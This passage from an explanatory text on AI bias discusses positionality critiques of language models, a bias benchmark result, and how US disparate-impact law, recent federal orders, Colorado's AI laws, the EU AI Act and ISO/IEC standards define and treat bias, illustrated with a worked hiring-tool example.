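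Murray-Rust and colleagues would ask instead what position a model's answers reflect. Positionality, a term from feminist theories of knowledge, is the position from which a person sees and speaks, and some researchers publish statements of their own positionality. Companies tend to present their models as having no particular position. Neuman suggests that models could offer a view from everywhere because they contain so many people's perspectives. Murray-Rust and colleagues answer that a model does have a particular position, which people build up in layers through the texts a company collects, the workers who rate answers, the system prompt, the application and the conversation itself.

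At each layer, the makers' position, the behaviour they intend and the behaviour that results are considered separately. For example, the makers of C4, a large collection of web text, filtered it to remove harmful content, but the filter also removed African-American English and LGBTQ text.

This vocabulary suits some findings better than "bias" does. Röttger and colleagues found that Qwen, a Chinese model, most often wrote positively about China's political system, while the other models were more negative. Calling one of them biased requires a neutral account of that system for comparison, but saying that each model reflects where it was built does not. The next step is to find out who chose the training texts and the raters.

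The claim that open-ended text has no standard and no counterfactual is too strong. Anthropic's paired requests are counterfactuals, because the testers keep the topic and change the side. Stray and colleagues supply a standard for text that doesn't involve a decision. Both approaches involve choices that people can dispute, but so does demographic parity in lending. If the problem is that critics don't say what an answer is biased relative to, they can often fix it by naming the comparison, such as an answer that both sides would approve of.

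Some benchmarks for language models have correct answers. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which Anthropic ran on Claude Sonnet 5, includes a question about which of two book club organisers, aged 78 and 22, was forgetful. In one version of the story, the correct answer is that there is not enough information to tell. Another version adds that the 22-year-old could not remember some members' names. Sonnet 5 was right on 98.6 per cent of the questions without the extra information but on only 72.4 per cent of those with it, mainly because it often still answered that there was not enough information. It made this mistake slightly more often when the correct answer went against a stereotype. That small difference can reasonably be called bias, because the extra information establishes the correct answer.

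Even this benchmark depends on a decision about which evidence an answer may use. Someone who believes that older people forget more often might consider the 78-year-old the better guess in the first version. The benchmark marks that guess wrong because of its rule against judging a person by their age group. But the rule is public, and people who disagree with it can still agree on what score a model gets.

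A legal standard is harder still to replace. Suppose an employer uses a language model to write references, and the letters for women are weaker than those for men with identical records. A woman who loses a job because of her letter wants to know whether someone treated her unlawfully, and an account of the perspective the model's text reflects would not tell her. Murray-Rust and colleagues accept that the term "bias" works for decision systems that can be judged against an outside standard. Their argument is therefore strongest for essays, stories and conversation, and weakest where a text informs a decision about someone.

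Applying the concept to corporate products might look like a misuse, because feminist scholars developed it partly to explain why people disbelieve marginalised speakers. Murray-Rust and colleagues reply that the same analysis can explain why people believe chatbots too readily. They also address the objection that a model is not a person and has no life to speak from, arguing that users treat it as if it were speaking, which is enough to make its position worth describing.

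Describing a model's position is difficult in practice because it may not have a single one. Aldahoul and colleagues link their results to the role they gave each model, such as voter or judge. Murray-Rust and colleagues themselves cite a study in which the framing of the prompt explained about 90 per cent of the variation in models' answers to a political questionnaire. A useful statement of position would have to cover a particular product with its instructions in place, and someone would have to check the statement against the product's answers. If the answers systematically differed from the statement, the product would be biased relative to the position its makers had declared.

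## How laws and standards define bias

Whether an employer may use a language model that writes weaker references for women depends on the country and, in the United States, also on who brings the case. American law has two main theories of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, such as sex or race. Disparate impact means a practice produces unequal results for a protected group without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended it.

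### Two theories of discrimination

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers employment. The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, and Congress added it to Title VII in 1991, according to Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required new applicants for its better-paid jobs to have a high-school diploma and pass two aptitude tests. In the 1960 census, 34 per cent of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12 per cent of Black men. The company could not show that either requirement was related to job performance, and the Court ruled against the company without finding that it had meant to exclude anyone.

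A disparate-impact case now has up to three steps. The claimant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and a business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer with less disparity but that the employer refuses to adopt. Brightmine's *Trump Seeks to End Title VII Disparate Impact Liability* lists physical ability assessments, standardised tests, background checks and educational requirements among the practices that claimants have successfully challenged.

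A claim of disparate treatment usually requires proof of intent. The ban on disparate treatment protects men as well as women, so it also limits what an employer may do to reduce a gap between them. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or to set different cut-offs, by race or sex. An American hiring model that used post-processing to set a separate threshold for each group would therefore probably be illegal.

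### The four-fifths rule in numbers

Federal agencies have long used a rule of thumb to decide whether a gap in hiring is large enough to matter. It comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) and compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / highest selection rate of any group.

A ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose the college's 80 places were 80 jobs, with 100 applicants from each group.

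| Jobs for groups 0 and 1 | Selection rates | Impact ratio | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 30 | 50% and 30% | 0.60 | Fails |
| 44 and 36 | 44% and 36% | 0.82 | Passes |
| 40 and 40 | 40% and 40% | 1.00 | Passes |

The rule is looser than demographic parity, which only the last row meets. In the earlier example, the 44–36 allocation corrected the test's error but left the effect of bad schooling in place. It passes the rule by coincidence, because the ratio doesn't depend on what caused the gap.

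The ratio is unreliable for small numbers. If an employer hires 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.6, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 0.8. The ratio can also be close to 1 despite a large difference in failure rates when nearly everyone passes. Suppose 10,000 men and 10,000 women take a background check, and 98 per cent of the men and 95 per cent of the women pass. The ratio is 0.97, although women fail two and a half times as often and chance could not plausibly explain the difference. Under the guidelines, agencies should also consider statistical and practical significance, which allows for both problems.

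The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, plans to rescind the interpretive parts of these guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. According to National Law Review, the government's regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. National Law Review also reported that the change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. Title VII does not mention the four-fifths ratio, so a claimant could still use it, or any other statistic, to show a disparity.

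### What each theory assumes

A court can apply either theory without taking a view on whether groups are equally able. A person can support the ban on disparate treatment while believing that most tests are faulty. But someone who thinks the ban is enough must make a further assumption, such as that the records measure applicants accurately, as in the "what you see is what you get" (WYSIWYG) worldview, or that employers owe applicants only formal equality, whatever produced the records.

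Disparate-impact law rests on a suspicion that a sound procedure would select groups at roughly similar rates. This resembles the "we're all equal" (WAE) worldview, except that an employer can rebut the suspicion. To show business necessity, the employer must in effect provide evidence that "what you see is what you get" (WYSIWYG) holds for the particular test and job.

The theory therefore addresses measurement bias more than historical bias. The Court noted that Duke Power's Black workers had attended inferior segregated schools, but the company lost because its requirements were unrelated to the work. It could probably have kept a test of skills the jobs needed, even if those schools had left fewer Black applicants with those skills. An employer with a valid test has no general duty under Title VII to make up for inferior schooling.

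### Federal policy against disparate-impact liability

In April 2025, President Trump signed an order to end the use of disparate-impact liability as far as possible. In the order (Federal Register, 2025), he told agencies to give its enforcement low priority and to review pending cases and existing court settlements. He also revoked presidential approval of parts of the Justice Department's rules for federally funded programmes, and told the Attorney General to examine whether federal law overrides state laws that impose disparate-impact liability. The order could not repeal the 1991 amendment, because only Congress can do that.

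In the order, Trump mainly argues that the law should guarantee "equality of opportunity, not equal outcomes" and treat people as individuals. On this view, the threat of a lawsuit leads employers to abandon useful tests or balance their workforces by race, so a law against discrimination causes it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) likewise objects to policies that rebalance outcomes by race. Support also came from outside government, including the National Association of Scholars' *Trump Administration Ends Federal Disparate-Impact Theory Use*.

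Critics reply that intent is hard to prove. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025) says that federal agencies have used disparate impact to hold mortgage companies and other lenders to account, and predicts that more discrimination will go unchecked if agencies have to prove malicious intent. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order* adds that the order pushes agencies to ask courts to lift remedies the agencies have already won. Intent seems particularly hard to prove for a trained model. Nobody may have intended the gap in the hospital score that predicted cost, and the score's developer did not know about the gap until researchers looked.

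Trump's order overstates the law when it describes a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination, because employers can defend a practice that is job-related. The order's better argument is that a firm might rather balance its numbers than pay for a long defence, even one it would win. The order cites no figures on how often firms do that, or how often they respond by checking their tests.

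On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, went further and concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. It wrote that unequal effects should serve to "smoke out intentional discrimination" and create liability only when they strongly suggest it (quoted in Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional*, 2026). In reply, former agency leaders argue that decades of Supreme Court decisions have enforced both theories together, and that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined (summarised in Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*).

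They also object to the opinion's standard of proof, which treats selection procedures as "presumptively job-related" and rejects only those with no plausible connection to the job. The 1991 amendment requires an employer to justify a test that produces a disparity, whereas the opinion allows the test unless it is close to arbitrary. An employer could therefore keep a plausible test that measures one group badly.

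According to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, the opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in legislation. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) confirms that private and state-law claims remain available. A worker can therefore still sue over a practice the federal government has stopped pursuing.

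### Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality

A second order, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* of July 2025, concerns bias in what language models write. It allows agencies to buy only models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, means answering factual questions truthfully, giving priority to historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledging uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, means not manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

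The order gives as one of its reasons pictures that showed historical figures as the wrong race or sex, like the ones Gemini produced. Trump argues that the government should hesitate to regulate private models but has a duty not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy for an agenda. Critics in AP News' *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025) say the order pressures companies to censor their chatbots, and the article compares the approach to China's state-driven one.

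The order is harder to apply to explanations of group differences than to historical pictures, because it lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that make up DEI. If an official asks a model why women in a personnel file have lower ratings than men, a truth-seeking answer ought to consider prejudice among managers as one hypothesis. But an official hostile to the concept could see mentioning it as a failure to be neutral.

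The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) put the order into practice that December. In restating the second principle, the memorandum leaves out the words "such as DEI". It requires agencies to ask every vendor of a language model for:

- an acceptable use policy
- summary documents about the model, system or data
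- resources for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

Agencies that want more information can ask vendors for the results of bias evaluations, including tests with paired political prompts like those Anthropic uses. They can also ask about any changes a vendor made to comply with non-federal rules, which seem to include those of Colorado and the European Union.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued its own letter to contracting staff in May. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the Office extends it. It sets no passing score and gives no formula for neutrality, so vendors can comply largely through disclosure. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract and, under the order, may have to pay for removing the model.

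### Colorado's two laws

In 2024, Colorado passed Senate Bill 24-205, which would have required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". The bill defined this as unlawful differences in treatment or impact, but exempted systems that a company used to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI bias law in April 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case. The department objected to both the duty to prevent unintended disparate impact and the exemption. PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* explains the department's argument that, in hiring, a correction that helps one group must hurt another. That is true when the number of jobs is fixed, but if a faulty test has kept better candidates out, the people they would replace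 got their places only because of the fault. Whether the objection holds therefore depends on what the test measures.

Colorado replaced the law before it took effect, and the new text no longer refers to algorithmic discrimination, as CFO Dive notes. Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. Polis's office called it a step towards keeping Colorado a leading state for innovation, according to MLex's *Colorado Gov. Polis signs legislation amending state's AI law* (2026). EPIC, a privacy group that opposed the change, criticises legislators in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* for removing the duty of care and the requirement for risk-management programmes.

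Colorado's new law gives people information and a chance to appeal. A company must tell applicants when an automated system will materially influence a decision about, say, a job or a loan. After a refusal, the company has 30 days to explain the system's role. Applicants can correct factual errors in their data and ask for a review by a trained person who does not simply defer to the system, "to the extent commercially reasonable". But they have no right to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". A woman could correct the wrong graduation date in a personnel file, but not a prejudiced manager's rating of her, even though the rating is where measurement bias would be. She could still sue under Colorado's existing discrimination law, and the company could not use compliance with the new law as a defence.

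Laws in other places still address bias. Illinois House Bill 3773, in force since January 2026, bars employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups, and from using postcodes as a proxy for those groups. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the impact ratios of automated hiring tools after a yearly independent audit, but sets no minimum ratio.

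### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties about bias but does not define it. Article 10 applies to the data used to develop high-risk systems, which include most systems for screening job applicants. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system, must examine the data for biases likely to harm health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. It must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

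The standard for these duties comes from other laws. EU equality law has its own version of disparate impact, called indirect discrimination. It occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts one sex at a particular disadvantage and the employer cannot justify the practice as an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. The EU has no general four-fifths rule.

Article 10 also requires providers to formulate their assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". This comes closer than any of the American texts to requiring providers to state a worldview. A provider that trains a model on managers' ratings would have to record whether it assumes the ratings measure performance or only managers' opinions. The Act does not prescribe which assumption to make, but an auditor could challenge the provider's choice.

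Looking for bias often requires data on the traits that a model should ignore. EU data protection law restricts the use of special categories of data, such as ethnic origin, health and political opinions. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias when other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. These providers had to restrict access to the data and delete them after correcting the bias.

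The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, moves this exception to a new Article 4a. It also extends the exception to deployers, the organisations that use a system, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). The European Commission had proposed covering providers and deployers of all AI systems, according to the Council of the European Union. The EU's data protection bodies warned that processing under the exception should remain strictly necessary and have strong safeguards. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* describes strict necessity as the test in the amended Act.

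The Omnibus also delays the duties for high-risk systems, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. They now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 10 therefore does not yet apply to the provider of a hiring tool, although equality law already applies to the employer.

### The ISO/IEC definition

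The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define bias in their technical report *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (ISO/IEC TR 24027, 2021) as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups in comparison to others". Treatment here includes perception, representation and prediction as well as decisions. The report traces unwanted bias to human thinking, data and engineering choices, categories that overlap with NIST's.

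This definition is much broader than a legal one because it has no list of protected traits and no exception for differences that have a good reason. It therefore counts a spam filter as biased against spam, and a bank as biased against people who do not repay. The word "unwanted" marks which biases are objectionable, as "unfairly" does in Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition. A later specification, ISO/IEC TS 12791 (2024), describes ways to treat unwanted bias in models that classify or predict. Engineers can use these documents to find and record differences, but they need another source, such as the law or the client, to determine which ones are unwanted. Following the documents is voluntary unless a contract or regulation requires it.

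### One hiring tool under each set of rules

A company uses a tool to choose whom to interview. The tool does not receive applicants' sex, but it marks down career breaks. It selects 150 of 500 men (30 per cent) and 105 of 500 women (21 per cent), so the impact ratio is 0.7. The gap is about 3.3 standard deviations from what would be expected if the underlying rates were equal, and American courts would normally take a gap that large seriously.

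| Rules | What they mean for this tool |
|---|---|
| Title VII, disparate treatment | Permit the tool, unless someone chose career breaks in order to exclude women; forbid using sex to set a lower cut-off for women |
| Title VII, disparate impact | Let a rejected woman sue; require the company to show that the criterion is job-related and necessary |
| Current federal enforcement policy | Makes a case by the EEOC unlikely, but does not stop a private one |
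| The "woke AI" order and memorandum | Do not apply to a private employer; for a language model that an agency buys, require documents but no selection-rate test |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Require notice, an explanation after refusal and a chance of human review; require no bias audit |
| EU equality law | Requires the company to justify the disadvantage to women if someone brings a claim |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Requires the provider to examine the data for bias and take measures against it |
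| ISO/IEC | Count the gap as bias; leave open whether it is unwanted |

In Colorado, each of the 395 rejected women could find out what kinds of data the tool used about her, but the company would not have to tell her that it selected women at 70 per cent of the men's rate. In the EU, the company could compare selection rates by sex without using the exception in the new Article 4a, because sex is not one of the special categories of data, though ordinary data protection rules would still apply. It would need that exception or another legal basis to compare rates by ethnic origin, which is a special category.

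Suppose a developer finds that the tool predicts performance just as well without considering career breaks, and that the new version would select 140 men and 115 women, raising the impact ratio to 0.82. In a private case under Title VII, a claimant could offer this version as the less harmful alternative, and the company could lose by refusing it even if career breaks were somewhat related to the job. Under the AI Act, removing the feature would be an obvious measure for the provider to consider.

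The ten men who would no longer get an interview might complain that the company changed the tool because of sex. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled for firefighters after a city discarded the results of a promotion test because too few Black candidates had passed. The Court required a strong basis in evidence that keeping the results would have made the city liable. But it also said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to give everyone a fair opportunity. The company would therefore be safer changing the tool before the next round of applications than replacing a list of candidates it has already chosen.

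Lowering the cut-off for women until the rates are equal would be riskier still. The EEOC has also withdrawn its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action, and Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers can no longer cite good-faith reliance on them as a defence. EU law lets national governments allow some positive action for the under-represented sex, so such a measure could be lawful in some member states, within limits set by the courts.

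American employers must now also decide whether to calculate the ratio. Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the Justice Department's opinion complicates the choice to keep testing for unintentional bias. A company that stops testing avoids creating a record of the gap, but loses the chance to discover that a version without career breaks works just as well. A rejected applicant's lawyer could still ask for the hiring records and calculate the 70 per cent.
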